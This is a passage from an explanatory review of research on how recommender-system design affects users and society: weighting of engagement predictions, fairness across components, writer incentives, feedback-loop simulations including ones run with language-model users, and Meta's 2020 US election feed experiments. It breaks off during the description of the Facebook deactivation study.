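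Lerman's paper offers no formal model or new data, and the model of impulsive users only partly supports its conclusion. In that model, better predictions of session length would harm users if the most engaging content were also the most moreish, but would help them if that content had a longer span and the same value. Lerman also argues that platforms cannot protect diversity or stable preferences by adding them as terms to an engagement formula, and that society must limit the optimization itself. That may be true of harms that arise between users, but a good enough survey measure would be sufficient to address harms to individual users.

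### Accurate predictions, badly combined

Even if likes and replies reflect what users value and the platform predicts both perfectly, the order of two posts still depends on the weights it gives them, as it did with the flooded street and the dog photo.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with weights 1 and 10 | Score with weights 1 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.105 |
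| Post B | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.07 |

Post B ranks first whenever a reply counts for more than 1.2 likes.

Making a predictor more accurate can make the ranking worse. Suppose a reply is worth half a like to users, but the platform counts it as ten likes. If its reply model predicts a 3.5% chance of a reply for both post A and post B, A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.39, which is the right order. When engineers replace this model with a perfect one, B scores 0.64 and A scores 0.20. The excessive weight on replies did not affect the order before because the crude model's equal predictions added the same amount to both scores.

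*From Models to Systems*, a 2024 LinkedIn paper by Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, proves that good parts are enough under three conditions: the predicted chances match how often people react, the retrieval step gives every relevant item some chance of reaching the ranker, and the weights are proportional to what users value. Ranking items by the weighted sum of the predictions then gives users the most benefit possible. The proof assumes that a user's benefit is itself a weighted sum of measured reactions. It also treats each visit separately and assumes no effects on anyone else.

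The condition on weights is hard to meet when users differ. Suppose half of users value a reply as much as ten likes, and the other half value it as much as half a like. If the platform uses one set of weights for everyone and shows post B, each user in the first group gets a value equal to 0.64 likes. Each user in the second group gets 0.07, although post A would have given them 0.105.

Hsu and colleagues derived an upper limit on such gaps between two groups of otherwise similar users. One part of the limit shrinks as the models become more accurate. The rest depends on how far the platform's weights are from each group's and would remain even if every model were perfect. Separate weights for each group would help, but platforms usually avoid treating people differently by demographic group.

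The retrieval step can also cause problems. In *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems*, Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2021) studied systems in which several retrieval models each nominate one item and a ranker picks among them. They measured regret, the reward a system loses by not showing the best item. Total regret is the loss from the retrieval models failing to nominate the best item plus the loss from the ranker failing to pick the best nominee.

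They show that if a ranking method guarantees low regret whatever candidates it receives, the guarantee still holds inside the larger system, so engineers can train the ranker as if it worked alone. The same is not true of retrieval. In one of their examples, three items have average rewards of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. One retrieval model always nominates the first item. Another chooses between the second and third, but it uses only two of the three features that describe the items, and on those two the first item is the exact opposite of the third.

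If engineers train this model on feedback about all three items, the first item's reward lowers the model's estimate of the third item's reward to (1 − 0.25)/2, or 0.375, so the model nominates the second. Even a perfect ranker then earns 0.5 instead of 1, however much data the system collects. Training the model only on its own two items solves this problem, but Hron and colleagues also constructed a case where that method fails and training on all the items works.

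These failures occur because the retrieval model is too simple to represent the rewards correctly. A more capable model would avoid them, but platforms keep retrieval models simple for speed. Using more retrieval models also helps. In an experiment with Amazon product data, about one item in ten earned the best reward, so ten models each nominating one item at random would include at least one such item about 65% of the time. Two-stage systems in these experiments did better than equally limited models working alone, so interactions between parts can also improve a system. All of these results concern the quality of recommendations, which is narrower than their social effects.

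### When fair parts make a fair system

Fairness researchers have tested directly whether a property of the parts carries over to the whole. *Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Google, begins with a bookshop that ranks books by the chance of a click multiplied by the predicted rating.

| Author | Chance of a click | Predicted rating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
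| Non-white | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Non-white | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| White | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| White | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

Ranking by either prediction alone puts the non-white authors first and last and the white authors in the middle, so each group has one book in the top half. Ranking by the product of the two predictions puts both white authors in the top half, because the books that do moderately well on both predictions have higher products than the books that do well on only one.

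Wang and colleagues then looked for conditions that rule this out. If fairness is judged only by how many of a group's items reach the top half, it carries over from the parts to the whole when the logarithms of the scores, and their sums, are distributed symmetrically within each group. In a simulation with two independent scores, correcting both reduced the gap in exposure from 0.53 to about 0.04. When the two scores were negatively correlated in one group, the same correction left a gap of 0.25.

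They also examined a large recommender system in real use, with one model for clicks and two for satisfaction. They measured how often the system ranked an item the user clicked above an unclicked item from the other group. It did so 74% of the time when the clicked item came from one group, but only 59% when it came from the other. In an offline simulation, correcting any single model left a gap of at least 7 percentage points, while correcting all three left about 2. When they then retrained all three models independently, each with a penalty for unfairness, the remaining gap was 1.3 points.

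Here, aligning the components was nearly enough. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models' scores being correlated, so they seldom pulled the ranking in opposite directions. The simulation also correctly predicted that engineers would have to correct every model.

The models' individual test results would have been a less reliable guide. The second satisfaction model had a slightly larger gap than the click model (10.8 points against 10.2), but correcting it reduced the overall gap only about half as much. The researchers had to recompute the whole ranking to find this out, which they could do because this kind of fairness depends only on scores and recorded clicks, not on how people respond to the new ranking.

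### Writers who adapt to the ranking

A simple model shows how writers' responses to a ranking can change a whole feed. Suppose 100 writers compete for a fixed number of views, and each gets views in proportion to their post's score. With weights of 1 and 10, a post like A scores 0.20 and a post like B scores 0.64. If everyone writes posts like A, each writer gets 1% of the views. One writer who switches to posts like B gets 0.64/(99 × 0.20 + 0.64), or 3.1%. The others have the same reason to switch, and once they all have, each is back at 1%, but every post in the feed is now the kind that provokes replies.

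Writers may switch to posts like B even if they dislike writing them. Suppose writing one is as unpleasant as losing half a percentage point of the views. Each writer still does better by switching, whatever the others do, so they all switch and end up worse off than when they started. For nobody to want to switch first, the dislike would have to be worth more than about 2.1 points. With weights of 1 and 0.5, post A has the higher score, so a writer gains nothing by switching.

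The reply predictor is perfect throughout, and writers gain by switching because it is accurate. With the crude model that predicted a 3.5% chance of a reply for every post, posts like A would have scored higher even at a weight of 10. Writers respond this way only if they know roughly what the ranking rewards, compete for limited attention, and can easily change their style. Aligning the components would be enough if the score matched each post's value to everyone it affected, because writers competing for a high score would then be competing to write better posts.

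### When extreme users do most of the sharing

News items also compete for attention when nobody changes what they write. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) used a model to show how a ranking could then favour extreme items even though the platform has no political aim. The platform counts clicks and "highlights" (likes or shares) without error and updates the ranking after each user, with no model to retrain.

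The users want to learn about some fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each has a private opinion, and each news item makes its own estimate. Opinions and estimates both follow bell curves centred on the truth. The model then makes three assumptions about behaviour:

- Before clicking, users can see only which side an item is on, and most prefer their own side.
- Users click more on items that are higher in the ranking.
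- After clicking, users highlight an item only if it is close to their own opinion, and people with extreme opinions highlight more often.

In one version of the third assumption, someone at the centre never highlights. Someone one standard deviation away is willing to do so 39% of the time, and someone two standard deviations away 86% of the time.

A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a highlight adds a further η. The share of clicks that goes to items with estimate y is then roughly proportional to

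(1 + η · h(y)) · f(y)

where f(y) is how common such items are and h(y) is how often readers highlight them. Suppose readers highlight 5% of the moderate items they open and 20% of the extreme ones. If η is 0, each click is worth the same to both kinds of item. If η is 20, a click on a moderate item adds 2 to its popularity on average and a click on an extreme item adds 5.

Germano and colleagues proved that a larger η increases engagement, misinformation and polarization, provided that items are no more spread out than opinions. Misinformation here is the average distance between the truth and what people click on, and polarization is the difference between what the two sides click on, not their feelings about each other. In simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6 and polarization from 1.8 to 2.8. The proof assumes that an item's expected rank falls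 linearly as its popularity rises, an approximation that the simulations support.

A platform that cares only about engagement would therefore make η as large as possible, while a society that cares only about misinformation and polarization would want it near zero. Germano and colleagues propose taxing each highlight, which would lead the platform to lower η without requiring officials to judge which posts are true.

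The harmful effects depend on who does the highlighting. If people at the centre are as willing to highlight as people at the extremes, raising η still increases engagement but reduces misinformation and polarization. This is because most people have opinions near the truth, so most highlights go to items near the truth. The same change to the ranking formula can therefore have opposite social effects in two populations.

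Earlier research provides some evidence for the model's assumption about extreme users. Among more than 10 million American Facebook users, shares of political news were concentrated at the two ideological extremes, while shares of sport and entertainment were not. Under this model, rewarding shares would do harm in politics but could help people find a good restaurant. A platform that knew who shared what could predict the direction of the effect and set a separate weight for each topic. It would need to study its users to learn this, because the ranking formula and the accuracy of the counts are the same in both cases.

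Personalization, by contrast, gives more weight in the ranking to the behaviour of people on the user's own side. This increases engagement and polarization regardless of who does the highlighting. Misinformation hardly changes, because users mostly see their own side's errors in place of the other side's.

Germano and colleagues also found survey evidence from around the time of Facebook's 2018 ranking change that is consistent with their model. But the model uses a fixed stock of news items, so it leaves out how writers respond. If writers could adapt, as in the 100-writer example, extreme items would probably become more common as well as more prominent.

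## Simulations of feedback loops

The theoretical models described so far follow one video, or a few kinds of post, through the loop. A simulation can do the same for hundreds of users and thousands of items over simulated months or years. Researchers can then see how both total demand and each person's choices change.

### How a simulation runs

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, built a typical example from the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers. Its items are 1,561 product categories, such as coffee and vitamins. The simulation works as follows:

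1. Six months of real purchases train the recommender and set up the rule by which simulated shoppers choose.
2. On each simulated day, the customers who bought something on the matching real day go shopping, and they buy the same number of items as they did then.
3. For each purchase, the shopper follows the recommender with probability η, called the adoption rate, and picks from its list of 20 items. Otherwise the shopper picks from a shortlist made up of popular items (40%), the shopper's own past purchases (40%) and items the shopper has never bought (20%).
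4. At the end of each month, the recommender retrains on recent data, which now include simulated purchases.
5. After 24 months, the researchers compare runs with different adoption rates.

A shopper who ignores the recommender picks item i from the shortlist with probability

P(i) = e^(V_i/τ) / Σ e^(V_j/τ)

Here V_i is the item's appeal, the sum covers the whole shortlist, and τ sets how random the choice is. If two items have appeals of 2 and 1, the shopper picks the more appealing one 73% of the time when τ is 1 and 88% of the time when τ is 0.5. Appeal in this simulation depends on an item's overall popularity, a bonus for rare items and random noise, so personal taste affects the choice mainly through which items are on the shortlist.

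Most studies measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 when all items sell equally well and approaches 1 when a single item takes all the sales. For d items with sales w₁ to w_d and average sales w̄,

G = Σ |w_i − w_j| / (2d²w̄)

where the sum covers every ordered pair of items. To measure how alike two users are, researchers often use the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both have bought divided by the number that at least one of them has bought.

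Researchers can also run the same simulated world twice and change one thing. Li, Shao and Lyu (2026) did this in *CoSimRec* to study coordinated accounts that promote chosen items. Each pair of runs had the same users, items and recommender, but only one run had the coordinated activity. The promoted items gained almost nothing when recommendations were random. With popularity ranking and data from the music service Last.fm, their share of the places in ordinary users' recommendations rose by 47 percentage points.

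This shows that popularity ranking can spread a coordinated campaign to users who are not part of it. The 47 points depend on how many coordinated interactions the researchers added and how they assumed users respond, so they are not an estimate for any real music service. Li, Shao and Lyu say they used simulated users for controlled comparison and did not calibrate them to real clicking or listening. Like the earlier simulations of shifting tastes, theirs shows that a mechanism can work, but measuring the size of any real-world effect requires data on real people.

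### The first studies

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. Each user weighed an item's appeal against its place in the list, so an item in tenth place had to be about six times as appealing as the first to be chosen.

In one version of the simulation, the algorithms trained once, after 50 rounds. Users with similar profiles briefly became more alike, then returned to the level of similarity that ideal recommendations would have produced. In the other version, the algorithms retrained in every round after the tenth. Users became more alike than they would have with ideal recommendations, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in the value they got from their choices. The users who got the least value tended to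 be those whose choices had converged most.

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues modelled a user whose interest in an item rises by a small step after each click and falls by the same step each time the user sees the item and does not click. When the interest is 0, the user clicks half the time, so the expected change is zero. When it is 1, the user clicks 73% of the time, and with a step of 0.01 each showing raises the interest by 0.0046 on average, which makes the next click more likely. Jiang and colleagues proved that under mild conditions such interests drift towards extremes.

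A recommender that knew the user's interests exactly narrowed them faster than two standard learning algorithms did, and random recommendations were slowest. In this model, then, improving accuracy predictably harms the user. But the narrowing is an assumption of the model, since even random recommendations eventually produce it. Continually adding new items can prevent it, because the system can then limit how often it shows each one.

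Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started their simulation from a million real film ratings by 6,040 people. Over 20 rounds, three algorithms recommended increasingly popular films and covered less of the catalogue. Women supplied about a quarter of the ratings, and their recorded tastes moved further from their starting point than men's did, and towards the average of the whole group. Mansoury and colleagues stress that these are changes in the system's stored profiles, which need not match changes in what people like. The simulated users accepted films based only on rank, regardless of whether the films suited their tastes.

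### Broader baskets, narrower demand

These studies mostly describe narrowing, but Barlacchi and colleagues more recently found that a recommender can spread each person's purchases more evenly while concentrating purchases overall on fewer items. An invented example shows how this can happen. Three shoppers each buy four items, first without recommendations and then with them.

| Purchases, before → after | Coffee | Tea | Paint | Rope |
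|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 → 2 | 3 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Ben | 1 → 2 | 0 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Cara | 1 → 2 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 3 → 1 |
| **Total** | **3 → 6** | **3 → 3** | **3 → 2** | **3 → 1** |

Every shopper now buys three kinds of product instead of two, and each one's personal Gini coefficient falls from 0.25 to 0.17. But the shoppers have broadened in the same direction. Coffee rises from a quarter of all sales to half, the Gini coefficient for total sales rises from 0 to 0.33, and the average similarity between shoppers rises from 0.33 to 0.67. A survey of the three shoppers would show that each buys a more varied basket, even though the rope seller's sales have fallen by two-thirds.

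In the Amazon simulation, going from no adoption to full adoption reduced the average personal Gini coefficient by 11% to 35%, depending on the algorithm. Medium and heavy buyers accounted for nearly all of this reduction. Total demand, however, became more concentrated under most of the algorithms, by up to 28%. Barlacchi and colleagues note that Lee and Hosanagar found the same two effects in a field experiment at an online retailer, so the combination also occurs outside the simulation.

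The effects depended heavily on the algorithm. LightGCN, which learns from the network of links between users and items, ended up recommending only the 20 most popular items, and the similarity between users rose by 110%. NeuMF, a neural network and the most accurate of the seven algorithms tested, broadened individual users' purchases the most. It barely changed total concentration and made users 33% less alike. This study alone might suggest that a more accurate recommender is also better for variety.

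*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) tested eight algorithms on Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records. On the Amazon data, recommendations broadened individual purchases only mildly, but some algorithms sharply concentrated total demand. SpectralCF, for example, raised the collective Gini coefficient from 0.71 to 0.95. With 80% adoption of this algorithm instead of 20%, coffee sold 36% more and electrical outlets sold up to 86% less. On Last.fm, recommendations made individual listening much more even but hardly changed total concentration. The two halves of the earlier finding, more diverse individual consumption and more concentrated total demand, therefore each appeared strongly in only one dataset.

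Accuracy was a poor predictor of which algorithms would concentrate Amazon demand most. The three that did so ranked third, fifth and sixth of eight on the main accuracy measure. Catalogue coverage, measured in the same initial test, would have identified them. Their recommendations covered between 2% and 7% of the catalogue, while those of the other five covered at least 39%. So testing the recommender alone did predict an aggregate outcome here when the test measured coverage, partly because simulated shoppers at full adoption buy only what the lists contain. Coverage was less reliable on Last.fm, where the algorithm with the widest coverage was not the one that spread listening most.

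The personal Gini coefficient has a weakness that affects all these results. It measures how evenly people divide their purchases among the items they already buy, so someone who has bought coffee twice and tea twice scores 0, a perfectly even split. If that person then buys paint once, the coefficient rises to 0.13, as if variety had fallen. Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Under SpectralCF, Last.fm users divided their listening more evenly among artists they already knew, and the researchers do not count that as exploration.

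The 2026 study also tracked each run month by month, and personal Gini coefficients rose throughout at every adoption rate. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is illusory, but that seems too strong. The effect of recommendations should be measured by comparing runs with high and low adoption at the same date, and on Last.fm the runs with high adoption still had more even listening after two years. The coefficients rose even at zero adoption, so the recommender is probably not the only cause. Without it, simulated shoppers still return to popular items and to their own past purchases, which creates a feedback loop. Some of the rise may also be arithmetic. If the counts cover a person's whole history, someone who has bought three things once each starts with a coefficient of 0, and the first repeat purchase raises it.

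### Why simulations disagree

*Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite for collaborative filtering methods, which recommend what similar users liked. The paper simulated 1,000 users of a social network for 60 days. Users picked posts at random from a feed of ten, and posts disappeared from the system after 72 hours.

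| Ranking rule | Share of current posts shown to anyone | Gini coefficient of posts' exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 38.4% | 0.68 |
| Most reactions first | 1.8% | 0.99 |
| Collaborative filtering | 99.7% | 0.19 |

In the film simulation by Mansoury and colleagues, by contrast, collaborative filtering increasingly favoured popular items. Users' tastes cannot explain the difference, because users did not act on tastes in either simulation. The data probably explain it. Mansoury and colleagues began with real ratings, in which a few films were already far more popular than the rest, and those films stayed available. Morini and colleagues began with random reactions to posts that soon expired, so the algorithm never had a lasting pattern of popularity to learn. Morini and colleagues warn against taking their result as evidence that collaborative filtering on real platforms is free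 of popularity bias.

The choice rule explains other disagreements between the simulations. Chaney and colleagues gave users fixed tastes, and the excess similarity in their behavior faded when the algorithms stopped retraining. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, recommendations change the user's interests, so the loop continues even if the recommender learns nothing new. Retraining less often would reduce the problem in the first model but might do little in the second.

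Retraining schedules may also explain some of the differences between the two studies by Barlacchi and colleagues. In 2025 they retrained on the latest four months of data, and SpectralCF made users only moderately more alike. In 2026 they retrained on up to the latest year of data plus the initial data, and with full adoption SpectralCF more than doubled the similarity between Amazon users. The longer history might preserve old patterns of popularity, but the studies also selected customers differently, so the cause is uncertain. The 2025 paper lists the frequency of retraining as a question for later work.

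A platform's structure can matter as much as its algorithm. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues, 2026) simulated four simplified platforms and switched each from showing the newest posts first to ranking them by popularity. Each post had a quality between −1 and 1, and users preferred to share better ones.

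| Simulated platform | Who can see a post | Average quality seen, newest first | Average quality seen, by popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Members of separate communities | 0.364 | 0.364 |
| Facebook | Friends, groups and pages | 0.409 | 0.481 |
| Twitter | Followers | 0.423 | 0.482 |
| TikTok | Everyone | 0.382 | 0.032 |

The same ranking rule had no effect, helped a little or did great damage, depending on the simulated platform. On the simulated TikTok, a few of the earliest posts collected reactions, rose to the top and stayed there regardless of quality. Across ten runs with the same settings, the average quality that users saw ranged from −0.24 to 0.44, so even someone who knew every detail of the algorithm could not have predicted the outcome of a single run. The Reddit result is less informative than it looks because fewer than 1% of posts there reached anyone under either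 rule, so changing the ranking could make little difference.

Despite these disagreements, the studies agree that ranking by raw popularity concentrates attention. This happened in Morini and colleagues' simulation even though users reacted at random, so the effect does not require users to prefer sensational posts, or any other kind. When the simulation combined popularity ranking with the follower network, so that users saw mainly posts from accounts they followed, about three-quarters of posts reached someone, but exposure was as unequal among authors as under popularity ranking alone. The authors who already had the most connections gained the most.

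### Language models as users

The simulated users described so far follow formulas and cannot read posts. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o-mini to play 500 users of a small social network. Each user had a persona, including age, income, religion and party, based on a respondent to a large American election survey. In each of 10,000 steps, one user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Each user's timeline held five posts from accounts the user followed and five popular posts from other accounts.

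Three familiar problems appeared without any model trained to maximize engagement:

- **Political segregation.** About 92% of follower links stayed within the same political group.
- **Unequal attention.** A tenth of the users had 75% to 80% of the followers, and a tenth of the posts got 90% of the reposts.
- **Extra influence for strong partisans.** More partisan users had slightly more followers and reposts, but the correlations were only about 0.1, which means that partisanship accounted for roughly 1% of the variation.

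Larooij and Törnberg then tried six proposed fixes, in more extreme forms than a real platform would be likely to adopt.

| Fix | What improved | What did not improve or got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Show the newest posts instead of popular ones | Attention became much more equal | Segregation remained, and partisans' extra influence grew |
| Favour posts with few reposts | Attention became somewhat more equal | Segregation and partisans' influence did not change |
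| Favour posts from political opponents | Almost nothing | Users still engaged mainly with their own side |
| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | Segregation fell slightly, and partisans' extra influence fell substantially | Attention became slightly less equal |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Almost nothing | Users followed and reposted more |
| Hide users' biographies | Almost nothing | Attention became slightly less equal |

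The fix that favoured empathy and reasoning is close to component alignment, because it relies on a classifier that scores each post for these qualities. It improved two of the three outcomes, but it had a side effect because a small set of high-scoring posts took much of the attention. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may have stood out more against a neutral background under newest-first ordering, but they did not test this explanation.

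The researchers conclude that the problems may stem more from the structure of social media than from its algorithms. When users repost emotionally, they expose their followers to new accounts, which then gain followers. The results support this view better for segregation, which persisted under every fix, than for unequal attention. The original timeline selected half its posts by popularity. When the researchers removed that rule, the most-followed user's average follower count fell from 203 to 56, so a simple ranking rule caused much of the inequality.

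### Do simulated users behave like people?

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about American politics, including descriptions of echo chambers. When a model simulates a committed Republican who follows other Republicans, it may be reproducing a stereotype. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that such models are black boxes with built-in biases, and that simulations based on them are even harder to calibrate than traditional ones. Other researchers have found that simulated people vary less than real ones, that their characteristics can relate to their answers differently than in human data, and that repeating the same test can give different results.

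Larooij and Törnberg can reply that their main patterns also appeared with two other language models and match those in real social networks. However, the other models may share the same stereotypes, and matching a known pattern is weak evidence if many mechanisms can produce it. Morini and colleagues, for example, obtained highly unequal attention from users who reacted at random. The biography test is a somewhat better reply because segregation persisted when users could not see one another's biographies, although the posts themselves could still reveal a writer's politics.

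A more direct reply is to compare simulated users with people in an experiment. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) gave 13,835 simulated users feeds of 40 real posts from X and tested ways to increase engagement with reliable news. They compared the effect of adding news to the feeds with the results of a field experiment on YouTube. To account for differences in how much news was added, they divided the rise in news's share of engagement by the rise in its share of the feed.

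| | Rise in share of feed | Rise in share of engagement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, two news posts added | 4.9 points | 6.6 points | 1.33 |
| Simulation, four news posts added | 9.9 points | 11.0 points | 1.11 |
| People on YouTube | 12.0 points | 16.3 points | 1.36 |

The ratios are close, but the test is easy to pass. Users who picked posts at random would engage with news in proportion to how much of it they saw, giving a ratio of 1, so the simulation had to match only the small difference between 1 and 1.36. The two studies also measured different behavior. The people watched videos, while the simulated users liked, reposted and commented on posts or followed accounts.

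When Li and colleagues moved two added news posts to the top of the feed, engagement with news rose to 1.62 actions per step, compared with 0.23 when the same number of posts appeared at random places. They advise caution about the size of this effect because the language model receives all 40 posts as one long text and may give more weight to the beginning. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll through it. Even without any added news, 70% of the simulated users' actions went to the first three posts. Li and colleagues also left out 1,165 simulated users who never did anything, although real platforms have many silent readers.

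Both studies relied mainly on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Newer models are far more capable, but that does not make them better at imitating an ordinary user who is tired, distracted or uninterested in politics. Li and colleagues propose a harder test, in which researchers record a simulation's predictions before running the experiment on people. The test could start with a result from their own simulation, in which displaying news posts under a celebrity's name raised engagement almost as much as doubling the number of news posts. Li and colleagues know of no comparable experiment with human users.

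## Experiments run with Meta during the 2020 US election

Randomized experiments on real feeds do not depend on how well a simulation imitates people. Some of the largest come from the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, in which 17 academics worked with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms. In autumn 2020, the team changed what tens of thousands of consenting Americans saw on Facebook or Instagram and surveyed them before and after the presidential election.

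These were user-randomized experiments, which change the feed for only some users, chosen at random, as a platform's A/B tests do. If those users later differ from the rest by too much to be a coincidence, the difference must come from the feed. The academics also preregistered their analyses by publishing their plans before they had the data, which stopped them from picking whichever results looked most interesting.

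### Three changes to the feed

The three feed experiments each ran for three months, from late September to late December. Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). Guess, Malhotra and Pan also led a team that removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds (*Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions*, 2023). Nyhan, Settle and colleagues lowered the ranking of posts from friends, groups and Pages that shared the user's political leaning (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023).

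*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the researchers predicted a chronological feed would reduce both affective polarization and polarization over issues. They also thought removing reshares might reduce polarization, because people would see less inflammatory material.

Meta recruited participants with an invitation at the top of the feed, and few people accepted. The pool for the reshare experiment was 193,880 people, or 1.3% of those who saw the invitation. The final sample for the like-minded experiment was 23,377 people who had completed at least one survey after the election. To estimate effects on attitudes among all American Facebook users, the researchers gave more weight to participants from underrepresented groups.

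Meta's servers applied the changes, so compliance was nearly automatic. In the like-minded experiment, participants did not know which group they were in, and the only lapse was a technical fault that weakened the treatment on 2 and 3 November. Nyhan and colleagues demoted like-minded content as strongly as they could without leaving some feeds almost empty.

The table shows the Facebook results. The figures for the first two experiments come from Iyer and from the team's summary, published by the Center for Social Media and Politics as *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023).

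| Outcome | Newest posts first | No reshared posts | Fewer like-minded posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | −21% | −5% | No detectable change |
| Posts from like-minded sources | 53.7% → 48.1% | 53.7% → 51.1% | 53.7% → 36.2% |
| Posts from the other side | 20.7% → 18.7% | 20.7% → 19.7% | 20.7% → 27.9% |
| Share of political posts | +15% | Almost −20% | Slightly lower |
| Share of posts from untrustworthy sources | +69% | −31% | −28% |
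| Affective polarization | No detectable change | No detectable change | No detectable change |

People with the usual feed spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average monthly user, and people with the chronological feed spent 37% more. People with the chronological feed therefore spent about a fifth less time on Facebook than those with the usual feed (1.37/1.73 ≈ 0.79). They spent some of that time on TikTok and YouTube instead.

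On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced the share of uncivil posts by 43%, from 3.2% to about 1.8%, but raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources from 2.6% to about 4.4%. On Instagram, content from untrustworthy sources rose by 22% and uncivil posts did not become rarer. A platform that switched to a chronological feed to improve public debate would therefore have improved one of these measures on Facebook and worsened the other. These changes could also have had opposite effects on attitudes that partly cancelled out, which a comparison of average attitudes could not reveal.

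Removing reshares cut untrustworthy content by nearly a third, but it also cut political news by more than half, and much of that news was reliable. Guess explains that trustworthy sources are even more common among reshares than untrustworthy ones. Participants without reshares knew less about the news than the control group did, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers weighted the sample to represent Facebook's users.

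In the like-minded experiment, the average control participant saw 267 posts a day, 143 of them from like-minded sources. The average treated participant saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources. Posts from politically mixed sources replaced more of the missing like-minded posts than posts from the other side did. Treated participants commented on and reshared fewer like-minded posts in total, but they partly compensated by being more likely to do so with each one they saw.

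### How large an effect the results rule out

A null result is an estimate that researchers cannot tell apart from zero. It might mean that a change had no effect, or that the experiment was too small to detect one. The confidence interval, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, helps to tell these two cases apart. For an estimate of 0.01 standard deviations, an interval from −0.02 to 0.04 rules out all but small effects, while an interval from −0.50 to 0.52 rules out very little.

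Nyhan and colleagues found that the share of like-minded posts people saw fell by 0.77 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.80). They tested for effects on eight main measures of attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and beliefs about election misconduct. Seven of the estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than about 0.1.

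The eighth measure was how consistently people's votes and opinions of candidates matched their ideology. The estimated effect was 0.056, with plausible values from 0.001 to 0.111, but it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. If the effect was real, seeing fewer like-minded posts made people slightly more partisan, the opposite of what critics of echo chambers would expect.

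Across all eight measures, Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. An effect of that size is 2.4 points on the feeling thermometer if the gap in warmth between the two parties has a standard deviation of 20 points. They also found no significant effect in any of 272 comparisons within subgroups, such as strong ideologues and people with little digital literacy.

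The Integrity Institute, an organization of people who work on the safety of online platforms, puts the effect on affective polarization below 0.03 standard deviations, or 0.6 points on the same thermometer, for all three feed experiments in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* Part of this evidence reflects less than three months of treatment, because the first survey after the election began on 4 November, about six weeks after the feeds changed.

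The researchers substantially changed the contents of people's feeds, sometimes in several ways at once, without detecting an effect on polarization. They had predicted that a chronological feed would reduce polarization, but they did not detect a reduction.

### Removing political advertising, or the whole platform

Two other experiments in the project changed more than the ranking. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For the six weeks before the election, Meta replaced all political advertisements in some participants' feeds with other advertisements. About three-quarters of the participants completed the final survey.

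Allcott and colleagues found no significant effect on any of their nine main outcomes. They ruled out effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations on political knowledge, affective polarization, issue polarization, the perceived legitimacy of the election and political participation. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so 0.043 standard deviations is about two years of growth.

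One result shows why researchers correct for testing many outcomes. For another group of Facebook users, the experiment removed only the advertisements targeted with data supplied by the advertiser. This group's reported votes shifted slightly towards Donald Trump, and a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the treatment had no effect. But the researchers tested many outcomes, so a few such results were likely to appear by luck. After the correction, they estimated that about 16% of findings at least this strong would be false, above their limit of 5%. Removing all political advertisements did not have the same effect, so the result was probably a coincidence.

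The advertisements may have had little chance of changing minds. The median Facebook user in the control group saw about nine a week, and campaigns showed most presidential advertisements to their own supporters. Nearly half of the presidential advertisements were for fundraising, and about a quarter were meant to persuade.

The strongest treatment paid people to deactivate their accounts. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered 27% of them $150 to deactivate for the six weeks before the election. The rest received $25 to deactivate for only the first week, so the experiment measured the effect of staying deactivated for the remaining five.

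Compliance was harder to secure here, because participants could log back in at any time if they gave up the payment. The researchers gave each person a compliance score:

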